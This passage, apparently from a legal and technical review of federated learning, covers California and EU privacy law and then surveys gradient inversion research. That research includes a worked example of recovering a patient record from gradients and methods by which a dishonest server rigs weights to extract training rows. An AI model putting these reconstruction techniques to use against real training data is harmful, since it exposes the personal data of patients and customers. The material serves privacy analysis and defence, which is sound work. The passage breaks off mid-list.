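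A firm that trained one returns model on all three shops' orders would say it was improving its service, but a regulator might say it was combining the shops' records. The example supports the firm, but it involves only one client's data at a time. Fraud detection is an easier case, because service providers may use personal information for it even if the contract doesn't mention that use. The CCPA therefore gives companies less reason to avoid pooling data for fraud detection, one of the more commonly proposed uses of federated learning between companies.

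### Proportionality

Under the CPRA's data minimisation rule, a business may collect, use, retain and share personal information only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose. That purpose must match what consumers would reasonably expect, or be a disclosed purpose compatible with the context in which the business collected the data. Otherwise the business needs consent.

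Keeping the data in place does little to make an unexpected purpose acceptable. In one of the CPPA's examples, a cloud storage company uses customers' information to develop an unrelated facial recognition service. The agency finds only a weak link between providing storage and developing that service. Training the service on customers' own devices would not strengthen the link.

Federated learning is more useful for showing that a use is proportionate, because the regulations take account of possible harm to consumers and of safeguards against it. Another factor is whether consumers can tell that other companies are involved, which matters less if those companies never receive the records. The three shops have a fairly strong case even without federated learning, because the statute's list of business purposes includes internal research for technological development and improving a service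 the business controls. A listed purpose is easier to defend as compatible.

### Deidentified and aggregate information

The CCPA doesn't apply to deidentified information, which cannot reasonably be used to infer information about a particular consumer or be linked to one. The business holding it must also meet three conditions:

- take reasonable measures to keep anyone from associating it with a consumer or household
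- commit publicly to keeping it deidentified and not trying to reidentify it, except to test its own methods
- bind every recipient by contract to the same rules

The GDPR's test for anonymous data doesn't require a public promise. Passing California's test also takes more than removing names. An attacker who works out from an update that a particular woman's orders were in the training data has inferred something about her.

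The CCPA separately excludes aggregate information, which describes a group of consumers and cannot reasonably be linked to any one of them or their household. An update computed from the clothes shop's 200,000 customers fits this description better than an update from one person's phone. Secure aggregation would help the phone company's case, because its server would see only the sum of many phones' updates. Either company would still have to show that nobody could reasonably trace the result to an individual.

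These exclusions also weaken the incentive to use federated learning. If the shops can deidentify their order histories well enough, they can pool them and train in the usual way.

### Models that can output personal information

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1008 on 28 September 2024, and EPIC's *California Legislative Session Roundup* gives its effective date as 1 January 2025. The bill lists formats in which personal information can exist, including "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". In *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, Francis, Do and Gray describe the bill as focused on generative AI and large language models, and find it ambiguous.

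In a memo, the CPPA (2024) said the bill underscores that personal information can take various forms, which suggests the agency saw the bill as a clarification. The technology trade association CCIA (2024) called the wording inaccurate and complained that the bill didn't define "AI systems".

The test applies to a model regardless of how its developer trained it. A keyboard model that has memorised a stranger's phone number and can suggest it to other users seems to qualify. The returns model is harder to classify because it outputs a probability about a particular customer, and the statute counts inferences that go into a consumer's profile as personal information. On a broad reading, almost any model that scores people would qualify. A narrower reading, that the model must already contain the information it outputs, seems more plausible because the clause is about the formats in which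 information exists.

An earlier draft of AB 1008 would have covered updates more directly. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it named "the model weights of artificial neural networks", which are what clients send in federated averaging. The final wording might still cover an update, since a full set of weights is a working model that the server could run. Encrypting the update wouldn't be enough to avoid the law, because AB 1008 lists encrypted files among the formats personal information can take.

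If the finished returns model does contain personal information, giving each shop a copy could be a sale, and a customer could ask the shops to delete her information from it. The shops might refuse to retrain it by claiming "disproportionate effort", which the CPPA defines as effort that significantly outweighs the foreseeable effect on the consumer of not responding. That argument would be strong for one person's order history, but a shop with no proper process for handling requests can't use it.

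### Risk assessments before training

The regulations that took effect in 2026 mention federated learning by name, which the GDPR does not. They require a business to assess the risks before it starts certain kinds of processing, including these:

- selling or sharing personal information
- processing sensitive personal information, such as health data or precise location
- processing personal information to train technology that will make "significant decisions" about people with little or no human involvement
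- processing personal information to train facial recognition, emotion recognition or similar technology

Significant decisions concern finance, housing, education, employment and healthcare. If three recruitment agencies jointly trained a model to reject job applicants automatically, each would have to carry out an assessment, even if it kept its applications on its own servers. An agency that helped train the model but only let the others use it would need one too. The returns model would probably fall outside this rule, as long as the shops used no sensitive data.

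Each agency must document its purpose, the minimum information it needs and any safeguards it plans. The CPPA's examples of safeguards include federated learning, trusted hardware, homomorphic encryption and differential privacy. None is compulsory, but under the regulations, the goal of an assessment is to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks outweigh its benefits, so an agency with a borderline case has a reason to adopt one.

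Wyrick Robbins' *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-Making Technology Regulations* describes the training trigger as unique among the states. Francis and Gluck (2025), in *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*, report that the trigger was broader in early drafts, which covered "artificial intelligence" generally and technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision. The final version covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and it excludes advertising from significant decisions.

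These rules can't explain why anyone adopted federated learning before California began drafting them, and their effect so far is probably small. Businesses have until 31 December 2027 to assess ongoing processing that began before 2026. By 1 April 2028, they must send the agency summary information about assessments from 2026 and 2027.

### Hospitals, banks and insurers

The CCPA's medical exemptions are broad. Section 1798.146 of the Civil Code exempts patient information covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law of 1996, or by California's own medical confidentiality act. It also exempts hospitals, to the extent that they handle patient information as those laws require, and research that follows recognised ethics and privacy rules. Patient data deidentified to HIPAA's standard are exempt too, unless somebody later reidentifies them.

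Hospitals in Los Angeles, San Diego and Sacramento training the sepsis model would normally be subject to HIPAA and the state's medical privacy law rather than the CCPA. Many are nonprofit or public bodies that the CCPA wouldn't cover anyway. When an American hospital cites privacy law as its reason for choosing federated learning, it therefore most likely means HIPAA, which was passed twenty years before Google named the method.

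Section 1798.145 exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial privacy. This takes most retail customers' account and loan records out of the CCPA, but not all the personal information a bank holds. The CPPA treats insurers similarly, applying the CCPA to an insurer's records of website visitors who never applied for a policy, but not to the details someone submits for a fire claim.

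The financial exemption doesn't stop customers from suing over data breaches. If several banks pooled records on a million Californians, including Social Security numbers, and poor security let thieves steal them, damages would start at $107 per person, or $107 million. A breach at one bank in a federated system would normally expose only that bank's records. For banks, this may be a better reason to avoid pooling than the rules on sales.

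### A retailer and a streaming service in a clean room

Advertisers often use a data clean room, a controlled environment in which companies match or analyse their combined data under agreed limits. Suppose a retailer has 400,000 customers in California, a streaming service has a million subscribers there, and 120,000 people are on both lists. The companies run each email address through a hash function, which turns it into a fixed string of characters, and the clean room looks for matching strings.

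The law still covers the lists after they are hashed. The same address always produces the same string, so the string still identifies a person across both lists. DLA Piper's *FTC reiterates that hashed and pseudonymized data is still identifiable data* (2024) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, warned companies not to claim that hashing makes personal information anonymous.

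How the CCPA treats the project depends largely on what comes out of the clean room:

| Use | Output | Likely treatment between the two companies |
|---|---|---|
| Counting shared customers | The number 120,000 | Neither sale nor sharing |
| Measuring an advert's effect | Average spending with and without the advert | Neither sale nor sharing |
| Showing the retailer's adverts to its customers on the streaming service | A list of matched subscribers | Sharing |
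| Adding purchases to subscribers' profiles | Individual records | Sale, and also sharing if used to target adverts |

The CPPA gives an example very close to the third row. A clothing company hires a social media company to run its adverts and gives it a list of customers' email addresses. The social media company doesn't count as a service provider if it uses the list to find those customers on its platform. It does if it shows the adverts to women aged 18 to 30 in Los Angeles, because that relies only on demographic information. By the same logic, the streaming service is a third party if it targets the 120,000 matched people. If 12,000 of them have opted out with the retailer, the retailer must leave them off the list, so the campaign can reach at most 108,000.

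IAB's *Data Clean Rooms* (2025), a white paper from the digital advertising industry's trade body, concludes that the companies are selling personal information to the clean room's operator if they don't have a proper service-provider contract with it. Even with a contract, the IAB finds some regulatory uncertainty in California about the operator combining two businesses' data for measurement, analytics, campaign planning and adding to profiles. So the first two rows of the table are safe only with respect to their outputs. The IAB's caution is more credible because its members would benefit from a more relaxed reading.

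The IAB also calls it a myth that personal information doesn't "move" in a clean room. In one common design, each company's records stay in its own systems, and the operator's software reads them, matches them and immediately deletes its working copy. The IAB still counts this as disclosure to the operator. In federated learning, the operator never reads the records, but a lawyer would still ask whether sending it the updates counts as disclosure.

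FTC staff were blunter in a post of 13 November 2024, writing that most clean-room services don't preserve privacy by default, that many let both parties see all the data unless someone sets limits, and that clean rooms can increase the amount of data companies sell. A disclosure that would be unlawful elsewhere is also unlawful in a clean room. The FTC enforces federal law on unfair and deceptive practices, not the CCPA, and AdExchanger's *The FTC Thinks Data Clean Rooms May Have A Few Dusty Corners* notes that a staff post isn't an enforcement action and that no commissioner signed this one. The post still shows how the agency's staff would argue a case.

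Replacing the clean room with federated learning wouldn't solve the advertising problem. The two companies would need vertical federated learning, so both would have to take part in every prediction. If the retailer's half of the model helps the streaming service decide to show a particular subscriber an advert for shoes, the retailer has passed on something it inferred from her purchases. That looks like sharing, even though her order history never left the retailer.

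### How the incentive compares with Europe's

The CCPA gives companies a weaker reason to choose federated learning than the GDPR does. In Europe, pooling personal data without a legal basis is unlawful, but in California companies can often pool it lawfully by giving notice, signing contracts and offering an opt-out. Federated learning also helps more with the GDPR's limits on sending personal data abroad than with any other GDPR duty, and the CCPA has no general limit of that kind. The three shops could pool their records on a server in Singapore under much the same CCPA rules as on one in San Diego.

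The CCPA gives companies the most reason to use federated learning when they would otherwise exchange identifiable customer data, especially for advertising. Even then, it is usually cheaper to hire a service provider, use a clean room or exclude people who opted out. Few companies seem likely to build a federated system for the CCPA alone, except perhaps to avoid collecting data from phones or to limit the damage from a breach.

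Large companies often have customers in both Europe and California and may build one system to satisfy both laws. If such a company says it chose federated learning because of "the GDPR and the CCPA", this is poor evidence that California's law made a difference, because the GDPR alone may have been reason enough.

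## When model updates and trained models count as personal data

Training on patients' records counts as processing personal data, but it is less clear whether the resulting updates and finished model are personal data too. The GDPR's rules on transfers, storage and erasure apply to the updates that Lyon sends to the Berlin company unless those updates are anonymous. If they aren't, federated learning only reduces the amount of personal data sent. California has a partial answer in AB 1008, while Europeans have to work theirs out from one recital, a few court rulings and some guidance, part of it still in draft.

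### The test in Recital 26

Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, a person is identifiable if the controller or anyone else has a direct or indirect means of identifying them that is "reasonably likely to be used". The recital's one example of such a means is singling the person out. Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on objective factors, such as the time and money it would take with current technology.

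The test is whether identification is likely, so a theoretical possibility of identifying someone isn't enough. According to the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), a means of identification does not count if the risk is insignificant in practice, because the law prohibits identifying the person or because doing so would take disproportionate time, cost and labour.

*Identifiability, as a Data Risk* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2025) traces the test through three cases. In *Breyer* (2016), German federal websites logged visitors' IP addresses. Only the internet providers knew which subscriber had which address, but the websites could obtain that information through legal channels after an attack, so the addresses were personal data for them too. In *Scania* (2023), a manufacturer supplied vehicle identification numbers to independent repairers. The court held that a number is personal data for a repairer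 who can reasonably link it to an owner, and indirectly for the manufacturer that supplies it. In *IAB Europe* (2024), a string of characters recording a web user's consent choices was personal data for the trade body behind the system, because its members had to give it identifying information on request.

In all three cases, data counted as personal because of information someone else held. The Berlin company's lack of a patient list therefore doesn't settle whether it holds personal data, because its partners have one.

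### One set of comments, two answers

The most important recent ruling, the CJEU's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), went the other way. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, sold the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017 and then invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they were owed compensation. It gave each comment a random 33-digit code that only the SRB could match to a person, and sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had valued the bank.

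Several people complained that the SRB's privacy notice hadn't mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor sided with them and argued in court that coded data are personal data for everyone as long as somebody holds the key.

The court rejected that argument on 4 September 2025. The comments were personal data for the SRB, which had the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could not undo the coding or identify the commenters by other means, such as cross-checking the comments against other data. The case fell under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the court interprets the definitions shared with the GDPR in the same way.

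By this reasoning, Lyon's update could be personal data in Lyon and anonymous in Berlin. The court set two limits that would matter to the hospitals:

- If a recipient passes the data on to someone who can identify the people in them, they are personal data for that transfer and in the new recipient's hands.
- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the controller's view when it collects the data. The SRB had to mention Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone, so Lyon may have to tell its patients about the Berlin company on the same basis.

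The ruling also makes some alternatives to federated learning more attractive. If Lyon replaced its patients' names with codes and sent the records to an independent research institute, the records might be anonymous in the institute's hands too. Lyon would struggle to show this for records with 60 columns of test results and vital signs, and would probably find it easier to show for a model update. Still, an organisation that chose federated learning because its lawyers thought coded records were always personal data now has less reason to use it.

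Before the ruling, Stalla-Bourdillon argued that the comments should remain personal data for Deloitte because of a "feedback loop" in which Deloitte's analysis would go back to the SRB, which would use it to assess identified people. Federated learning also has a loop, since the combined model returns to Lyon after every round. But the argument is weaker there because Lyon mainly wants the model for future patients. The court's two conditions for Deloitte don't mention such a loop.

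### When a trained model is anonymous

In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB answered no in *Opinion 28/2024* (2024). Some models can never be anonymous, because their purpose is to supply personal data about the people they were trained on. One example is a voice generator tuned to imitate a particular person.

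Other models need a case-by-case assessment, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in their parameters. Such a model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood both of someone extracting their personal data directly from the model and of someone obtaining it through queries, deliberately or not.

Direct extraction is a particular problem for federated learning. A company that trains centrally can keep the weights on its own servers, let customers send queries, and filter the answers. The EDPB points out that such filters may do nothing against someone with direct access to the model. In horizontal federated learning, every client receives the full weights in every round it joins, so Boston can examine them for as long as it likes. In the hospitals' favour, regulators may accept less testing for an internal model than for a public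 one.

The EDPB's definition of a model also includes models that will be trained further. If Lyon sends the server its full weights after each round, each update arguably needs to pass the same test as the finished model.

A controller that claims a model is anonymous has to document the basis for that claim. The EDPB wants regulators to examine the choice of training data, methods that stop the model from fitting individual examples too closely, any use of differential privacy, and the results of simulated attacks. Good results are evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. If the documents don't show that the measures worked, a regulator can find a breach of the GDPR's accountability principle.

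The EDPB's list includes the ratio of training data to parameters. Lyon's extract has 20,000 patients and 60 columns, or 1.2 million values. A neural network with five million weights would have about four weights for every value, giving it ample capacity to memorise patient records. A simple model with 600 weights could memorise very little, because there would be 2,000 values for every weight. A consortium that wants anonymous updates might therefore strengthen its case more by choosing a smaller model than by adding cryptography.

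In June 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor and Spain's data protection regulator published a briefing on federated learning. They identify three places where personal data may occur: the client that trains on the data, the exchange of updates, and the model. They expect that reconstructing training data from updates will be complicated, will succeed for only a fraction of the data, and in most cases may not be possible. They still want each controller to determine at the outset whether personal data are involved, instead of assuming anonymity.

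They also consider local models just trained on a client's own data more likely to reveal those data. The hospitals could therefore finish with an anonymous model after months of exchanging personal data to build it. The briefing describes a technology and isn't a formal policy position, but a controller that ignored it would probably surprise a regulator.

### The EDPB's draft test for anonymity

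The most detailed guidance is the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. The EDPB adopted this draft on 7 July 2026 to update a 2014 opinion and set a 30 October deadline for public comments.

The draft offers two ways to assess whether data are anonymous. Under the contextual approach, a controller considers what each party that might hold the data could realistically do with them. This follows the legal standard closely, but the controller may overlook something a party could do and wrongly conclude that the data are anonymous. Under the simplified approach, the controller ignores the differences between parties and asks whether identification is possible at all. This errs towards treating anonymous data as personal. The simplified approach is voluntary, so it can't be used to prove that a controller has broken the law. The EDPB suggests that a controller could start with it and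 turn to the contextual approach if the data fail.

Both approaches use the same three criteria:

- **No record isolation:** the data contain no unique combination of values relating to a single person.
- **No linkage:** nobody can match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record of the same person in another dataset.
- **No inference:** nobody can draw a conclusion from the data that is both specific and meaningful.

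Data that meet all three are anonymous. The law firm William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard* explains that data failing one aren't automatically personal but need further analysis.

A hospital's update will usually pass the record isolation test. The EDPB defines a record as all the values known to relate to the same individual, and Lyon's weights reflect 20,000 patients at once. A phone's update is much less likely to pass. If the phone has one user, all its training data for that round came from that person, so the whole update looks like a single record and is almost certainly unique.

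Inference is likely to be the hardest criterion for hospitals. A conclusion is specific if it relates to one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights and interests, relies on the data under test, and could not have come from general knowledge or data about the general population. In one of the EDPB's examples, a bank learns from old loan records that people with certain characteristics tend not to repay, and concludes that a new applicant is a poor risk. The conclusion matters to the applicant, but she was never in the records, so it doesn't make them personal data about her. Similarly, a prediction that a new patient will develop sepsis doesn't make the sepsis model personal data.

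Chik and Gamper relied on a similar idea when they argued that training reveals nothing about a patient. Their argument works for people outside the training data, but those inside need a further check. The EDPB suggests producing the data twice, with and without a person's records, and checking whether the inference still works without them. Suppose somebody uses Lyon's update to conclude that a former patient had kidney failure. The conclusion came from general medical patterns if an update trained without her record supports it equally well, and from her record if only the original update supports it.

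Differential privacy rests on the same comparison, so it fits this criterion better than the other PETs. Lyon could also run the comparison itself, because it holds the records. Retraining 20,000 times would be impractical, so it would have to test a sample of patients, preferably including many unusual ones.

Unusual patients matter because an attack that works on one person is enough to make an update personal data. Suppose an attacker guessing who was in Lyon's training data is right only 51% of the time overall, but can be confident and correct about five patients with rare conditions. The update then contains personal data about those five. Lyon can't separate their influence from everyone else's, so it would have to treat the whole update as personal data. If the attacker can't tell which guesses are right, the EDPB doesn't count the attack as effective. A test report that gives only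 an average success rate doesn't show whether the attacker can tell.

The EDPB also cautions controllers against arguing that nobody has a motive to identify patients, because motives change and identification can happen by accident. It does not consider a contract that forbids partners from trying to be equivalent to a legal prohibition. Such a contract can support technical measures, but the parties may revise or ignore it.

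### Lyon's update as seen from Berlin, Munich and outside

Applying the draft to the sepsis project gives roughly these results, though a regulator might reach different ones:

| Who might identify a patient | Without secure aggregation | With secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| The Berlin company, if independent | Sees Lyon's update every round; personal data if an attack is reasonably likely to work | Sees only the total for 100,000 patients; better case for anonymity |
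| The Berlin company, as a processor | Must take Lyon's perspective; probably personal data | Must take the hospitals' perspective; uncertain |
| Munich | Sees the combined model and can subtract its own share | The same |
| An outsider | Sees nothing unless there is a breach, which could expose Lyon's update | Sees nothing unless there is a breach, which should expose only totals |

Without secure aggregation, an independent company in Berlin knows which model Lyon started from and can compare Lyon's updates from one round to the next. A lack of computing power is unlikely to stop it. The EDPB thinks time and cost wouldn't generally prevent anyone from running existing techniques, and it expects AI agents to make those techniques even cheaper.

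The company lacks information about patients. To test whether a particular woman was in Lyon's training data, it would usually need a copy of her record or something close to it. In one of the EDPB's examples, a research institute reasons that nobody likely to obtain its table would know which patients were in it, and the company could make a similar argument. That argument is weaker against an attack that reconstructs records from the update. A reconstructed set of 60 medical values could easily be unique, and the company would then have to consider whether the values could be used to single out a patient.

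The assessment changes if the company is only a processor. According to the EDPB, a party that handles data on another's behalf must assess the data from the other party's perspective. The question is then whether Lyon could learn something about a patient from the update, and Lyon is best placed to do so because it has all the records. The same update could therefore be anonymous for an independent company but personal data for one that only follows instructions. Lyon might object that it learns nothing new from its own update. It is unclear whether the EDPB would accept this, since the comments in the SRB case remained personal data for the SRB even though it already knew who had written them.

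Secure aggregation doesn't change what Munich sees, because Munich receives only the combined model with or without it. Munich can still subtract its own share, as Boston can. In a similar example in the draft, six engineers earn €550,000 between them and five of them earn €480,000, so the sixth must earn €70,000. Munich would need Boston's help to isolate Lyon's update, and the EDPB would take that help into account if the two hospitals were reasonably likely to cooperate.

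Unlike the company, Munich also has medical records with the same columns. If a patient moved from Lyon to Munich, her new hospital could use her record to test whether she was in Lyon's training data. A positive result for the sepsis model might reveal little beyond a hospital stay, but for a model trained only on people with HIV, it would reveal her diagnosis.

If security is good, the EDPB assumes that only authorised users have access, so outsiders matter less. But its list of potentially relevant parties includes rogue employees, cybercriminals and foreign intelligence agencies. Stalla-Bourdillon had criticised the CJEU's approach for not expressly covering unintended recipients, and the draft largely corrects that omission. If the hospitals published the finished model, anyone could examine it, including patients' relatives and journalists. The contextual approach would then lead to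 much the same result as the simplified one.

Secure aggregation protects privacy more for phones than for a few hospitals. When a server combines updates from 1,000 phones, it replaces 1,000 single-person records with one statistic about 1,000 people. Combining updates from three hospitals only turns three large groups into one larger group. The cryptography is not sufficient by itself in either case. The EDPB accepts that encryption can support anonymisation by limiting who can read the data, but a controller must still consider whether somebody could reverse the encryption and what the readable total reveals.

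### Advice to combine techniques

The UK's regulator, the ICO, gives similar practical advice without using the EDPB's three criteria. It considers the risk of leaks higher if an attacker can watch the model change over time, see a single client's update, or manipulate the model. Secure aggregation mainly addresses the risk of exposing a single client's update, so the ICO also recommends other privacy-enhancing technologies and ordinary encrypted connections. This guidance is under review following the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act.

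The ICO's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), a blog post based on its work with teams in a UK–US competition, adds a "motivated intruder" test, in which an organisation asks at each stage whether a determined and reasonably competent person could identify someone. The test assumes that this person has a motive, so the organisation can't argue that nobody would try.

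The ICO also warns in the post that differential privacy doesn't automatically make an output anonymous. Any finite ε formally counts as differential privacy, including values so large that they guarantee almost nothing. A consortium that reports using differential privacy without giving its ε has therefore said little about whether its model is anonymous.

*Federated Machine Learning, Privacy-Enhancing Technologies, and Data Protection Laws in Medical Research* (Brauneck et al., 2023) reviewed the debate up to 2022. It screened 6,498 articles and kept 56, of which 37 discussed whether models are personal data. Some authors thought that updates to local models are anonymous because training removes the link to individuals. Others thought that the updates carry traces of the training data that can act like a fingerprint.

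Brauneck and colleagues concluded that local models are personal data unless the participants add differential privacy and secure multiparty computation, such as secure aggregation. They were less sure about the combined model, calling it "likely" personal data in the abstract but describing its status as uncertain in the discussion. Overall, they concluded that medical researchers need to combine federated learning with both techniques, and that the combination is secure enough to satisfy the GDPR.

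Combining the techniques is sensible advice, but the claim that this satisfies the GDPR goes too far. Even if the combination worked perfectly, Lyon would still need a legal basis and an exception for health data before it trained on any records. Brauneck and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assess the quality of the publications and knew of no court decisions on the subject, so their review is mainly evidence of what scholars thought. Some of its funding came from FeatureCloud, an EU project on federated learning, which is a mild reason for caution about its favourable conclusion.

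The review points out that if the server adds the noise, the clients have to trust it, because it sees their updates first. Noise added in Berlin could help make the finished model anonymous, but it can't change the status of the update that Lyon has already sent. To protect that update, Lyon would have to add noise before sending it, or the hospitals would have to use secure aggregation as well. Adding noise also tends to make the model less accurate, which is a serious drawback if doctors will use it to look for sepsis.

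### What remains undecided

The EDPB may still change its guidelines before adopting a final version. Its rule that processors take the controller's perspective seems especially open to challenge. The EDPB bases this rule on the GDPR's purpose, arguing that controllers could otherwise avoid the law by outsourcing. That argument is persuasive when a retailer sends customer records to an agency, but less so when a company receives only a total computed from 100,000 patients' data.

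The SRB case has left questions open too. The CJEU sent the dispute back to the lower court, according to the Official Journal's notice of the ruling, *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025). The judgment explains when coded comments can be anonymous for a recipient, but written comments are very different from a list of model weights. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* (2026) reports that the EDPB consulted 115 participants after the ruling, partly for its unfinished guidelines on pseudonymised data.

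There is also no agreed way to turn "insignificant" into a number. An engineer can state that a model has an ε of 2, but neither the court nor the EDPB has set a threshold for ε. An attack that succeeds on three patients in 20,000 is easier to assess, because the EDPB's draft doesn't allow a controller to disregard them as a small percentage. If the attacker could identify those patients with confidence, the model isn't anonymous.

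A proposed change to the GDPR's definition of personal data could again affect which model updates and trained models count. For now, a cautious consortium will treat its updates as personal data unless it has tested them and can show that they are not.

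## Experiments that recover personal data from federated training

Researchers have tested for years how much a model update reveals about the training data, mostly by trying to reconstruct training records from the update, a technique called gradient inversion. Their results depend heavily on the kind of data, whether the server follows the training protocol, and the batch size (the number of records averaged into one training step).

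### Why a gradient can reveal a record

In the simplest layer of a neural network, each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and then adds a constant called a bias. Suppose a patient's record consists of two numbers, two days in hospital and a lactate level of 5, so the input is (2, 5). Suppose too that the neuron's error is 0.5, meaning that the model's overall error would rise by 0.5 for each unit added to the neuron's output. The gradients are then:

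- for the weights, error × input = 0.5 × (2, 5) = (1.0, 2.5)
- for the bias, the error itself = 0.5

A server that receives both can divide one by the other. (1.0, 2.5) ÷ 0.5 = (2, 5), which is the patient's record.

Averaging gradients over a batch makes individual records harder to recover. If a second patient has the record (6, 1) and an error of 1.5, that patient's gradients are (9.0, 1.5) for the weights and 1.5 for the bias. The averages over both patients are (5.0, 2.0) for the weights and 1.0 for the bias. Dividing the weight averages by the bias average gives (5, 2), a blend of the two records that matches neither patient. Many other pairs of patients would produce the same blend.

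A large batch doesn't always give this protection, because many neurons respond only to some records. If one neuron responds only to the first patient in the batch, the division returns (2, 5) again, however many other patients there are.

### The first attacks on images

Networks that process images usually start with other kinds of layer, so simple division doesn't work on them. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) used a search instead. The attacker starts with random noise, computes the gradient that this fake image would produce, and keeps adjusting the image until its gradient matches the real one. The attack recovered small photographs, including faces, almost pixel for pixel. With a language model, it recovered most of the wording of three sentences from a conference website.

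The attack needed favourable conditions. Zhu and colleagues replaced parts of the image network to make the search easier and gave it random weights, as at the start of training.

*Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) removed some of these conditions. Its method matched the direction of the gradient, ignored its size, and recovered some recognisable photographs from standard, fully trained networks. Two pictures of fish came out clearly, but one of a black swan revealed almost nothing. When the method was applied to the averaged gradient of 100 small images, most reconstructions were unrecognisable, but a few still showed the object plainly.

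Both experiments gave the attacker a gradient from a single client. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) says these attacks usually assume that the attacker can intercept a client's messages and knows the model's structure and weights. These assumptions are realistic for federated learning because an ordinary server knows the model and can read each client's messages unless the clients use secure aggregation.

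### Image attacks under more realistic conditions

In *SoK*, a review with its own experiments, Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested how well a server could reconstruct clients' images under more realistic training conditions. They assumed an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the protocol but analyses whatever it receives. They scored each reconstruction by how different it looked from the original, and treated any that scored above 0.1 as unrecognisable. With four small images, reconstructions from their basic search attack scored 0.02 after one training step, 0.12 after two and 0.25 after eight.

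Lyon's hospital would take far more steps than that. Training on its 20,000 records in batches of 64 would take 313 steps per pass. Du and colleagues also found that the attacks worked mainly on batches of fewer than 30 images with a resolution below 64 × 64, and only early in training. *CENSOR* (2025), which tested five attacks, also places most of the risk in the first few passes through the data. A consortium should therefore protect its first rounds most carefully.

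These results seem to conflict with those of Geiping and colleagues, who could still reconstruct an image after 100 local steps. But in that test the client trained repeatedly on a single image, and the attacker knew how many steps it had taken. A client with one record is a poor model of a hospital, though it may be a fair model of a phone with very little data.

Du and colleagues also argue mathematically that if a batch contains more numbers than the model has weights, some other batch produces exactly the same gradient, so an attacker can't be sure of having found the right one. This would apply if Lyon computed a single gradient from its whole extract with the 600-weight model, but not with the five-million-weight one. Even the small model's gradient could reveal something about one unusual patient.

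Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, made gradient inversion as easy as they reasonably could, and it still mostly failed. The server saw the gradient of a single image, knew its label, and targeted an image chosen because it seemed vulnerable. Of five modern image classifiers in their standard form, only Swin-T allowed the server to partly reconstruct the image, and adding a second image to the batch defeated the attack. The server recovered nothing from three object-detection models when the client trained them normally.

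Valadi and colleagues' results are good evidence that a curious server would struggle to rebuild ordinary photographs from a modern network, but weaker evidence about hospitals. They tested each setting on one target and excluded attackers who have learned what the client's images typically look like. They warn that common medical imaging systems, which often use small networks and low-resolution pictures, resemble the designs they found vulnerable. They didn't test tables of patient data. Five of the seven researchers work at Scaleout Systems, a federated learning company with an interest in the answer.

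### Servers that cheat

A dishonest server can send out a model built to contain a neuron that responds to one patient, instead of waiting for one to appear. *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (2021) reported that rigged weights let a server extract far more data than it could by passively observing an ordinary model.

The attack in *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant to the sepsis project because it recovers rows of a table. The server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights but a different threshold, so all the neurons calculate the same score for a given person. One neuron might respond to everyone who scores above 10 and the next to everyone above 11. After some rescaling, subtracting one neuron's gradient from the other's leaves only the contribution of the people who score between 10 and 11. If there is one such person, division returns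 her record. If there are several, the server splits that range more finely in the next round.

On 2,048 records from an American income dataset, this attack recovered every record within 11 rounds. It also included a test the attacker could use to identify when a slice held exactly one person. An earlier version had found nearly 1,000 correct records after four rounds, but also about 430 false ones that the attacker couldn't tell from the correct ones. Being able to tell them apart matters under the EDPB's draft test for anonymity.

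The main experiment used a small, fully connected network, which is realistic because such networks are common for tabular data. It was less realistic in having each client take a single training step on its whole dataset, since a hospital using federated averaging would normally take many.

The more serious doubt is whether a server could tamper with the model unnoticed. Du and colleagues rank malicious behaviour as the least realistic of the assumptions they reviewed. Wang and Li (2025) argue in *Hear No Evil* that these attacks either leave visible traces or depend on unusual conditions. If the server adds a layer to the model, standard software will typically report an error or ignore the extra weights. If it changes existing weights, a client can look for odd patterns. In the attack by Diana and colleagues, every neuron in the first layer has identical weights, which a simple check would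 catch.

The SEER attack is harder to spot because the server trains the rigged model instead of setting its weights by hand. It can recover one image from a batch of 512. Wang and Li found that SEER relies on clients taking only one training step and on batch normalisation, which many newer networks have dropped.

The argument from detection assumes that somebody inspects each model before training on it, so it is much stronger for hospitals than for phones. Lyon's engineers could do this, and a consortium could require them to. A phone's owner realistically can't, and the company that runs the server usually also writes the software on the phone.

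### Sentences from language models

Text was expected to be harder to recover than images, because small errors that barely affect an image can turn one name into another. According to *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025), researchers first borrowed the methods used on images, which worked only if the search started in a good place. Later methods analysed the structure of the gradients directly. One of them, DAGER, could recover entire batches exactly, according to *SOMP* (2026), which introduced a rival method for longer texts and larger batches.

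These attacks still required a server that could see individual updates, or at least fairly small batches. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, made the attacker an ordinary client who sees only the combined model. Munich would be in this position. The attack works roughly like this:

1. The client compares the model before and after a round, which gives the average gradient, and subtracts its own contribution.
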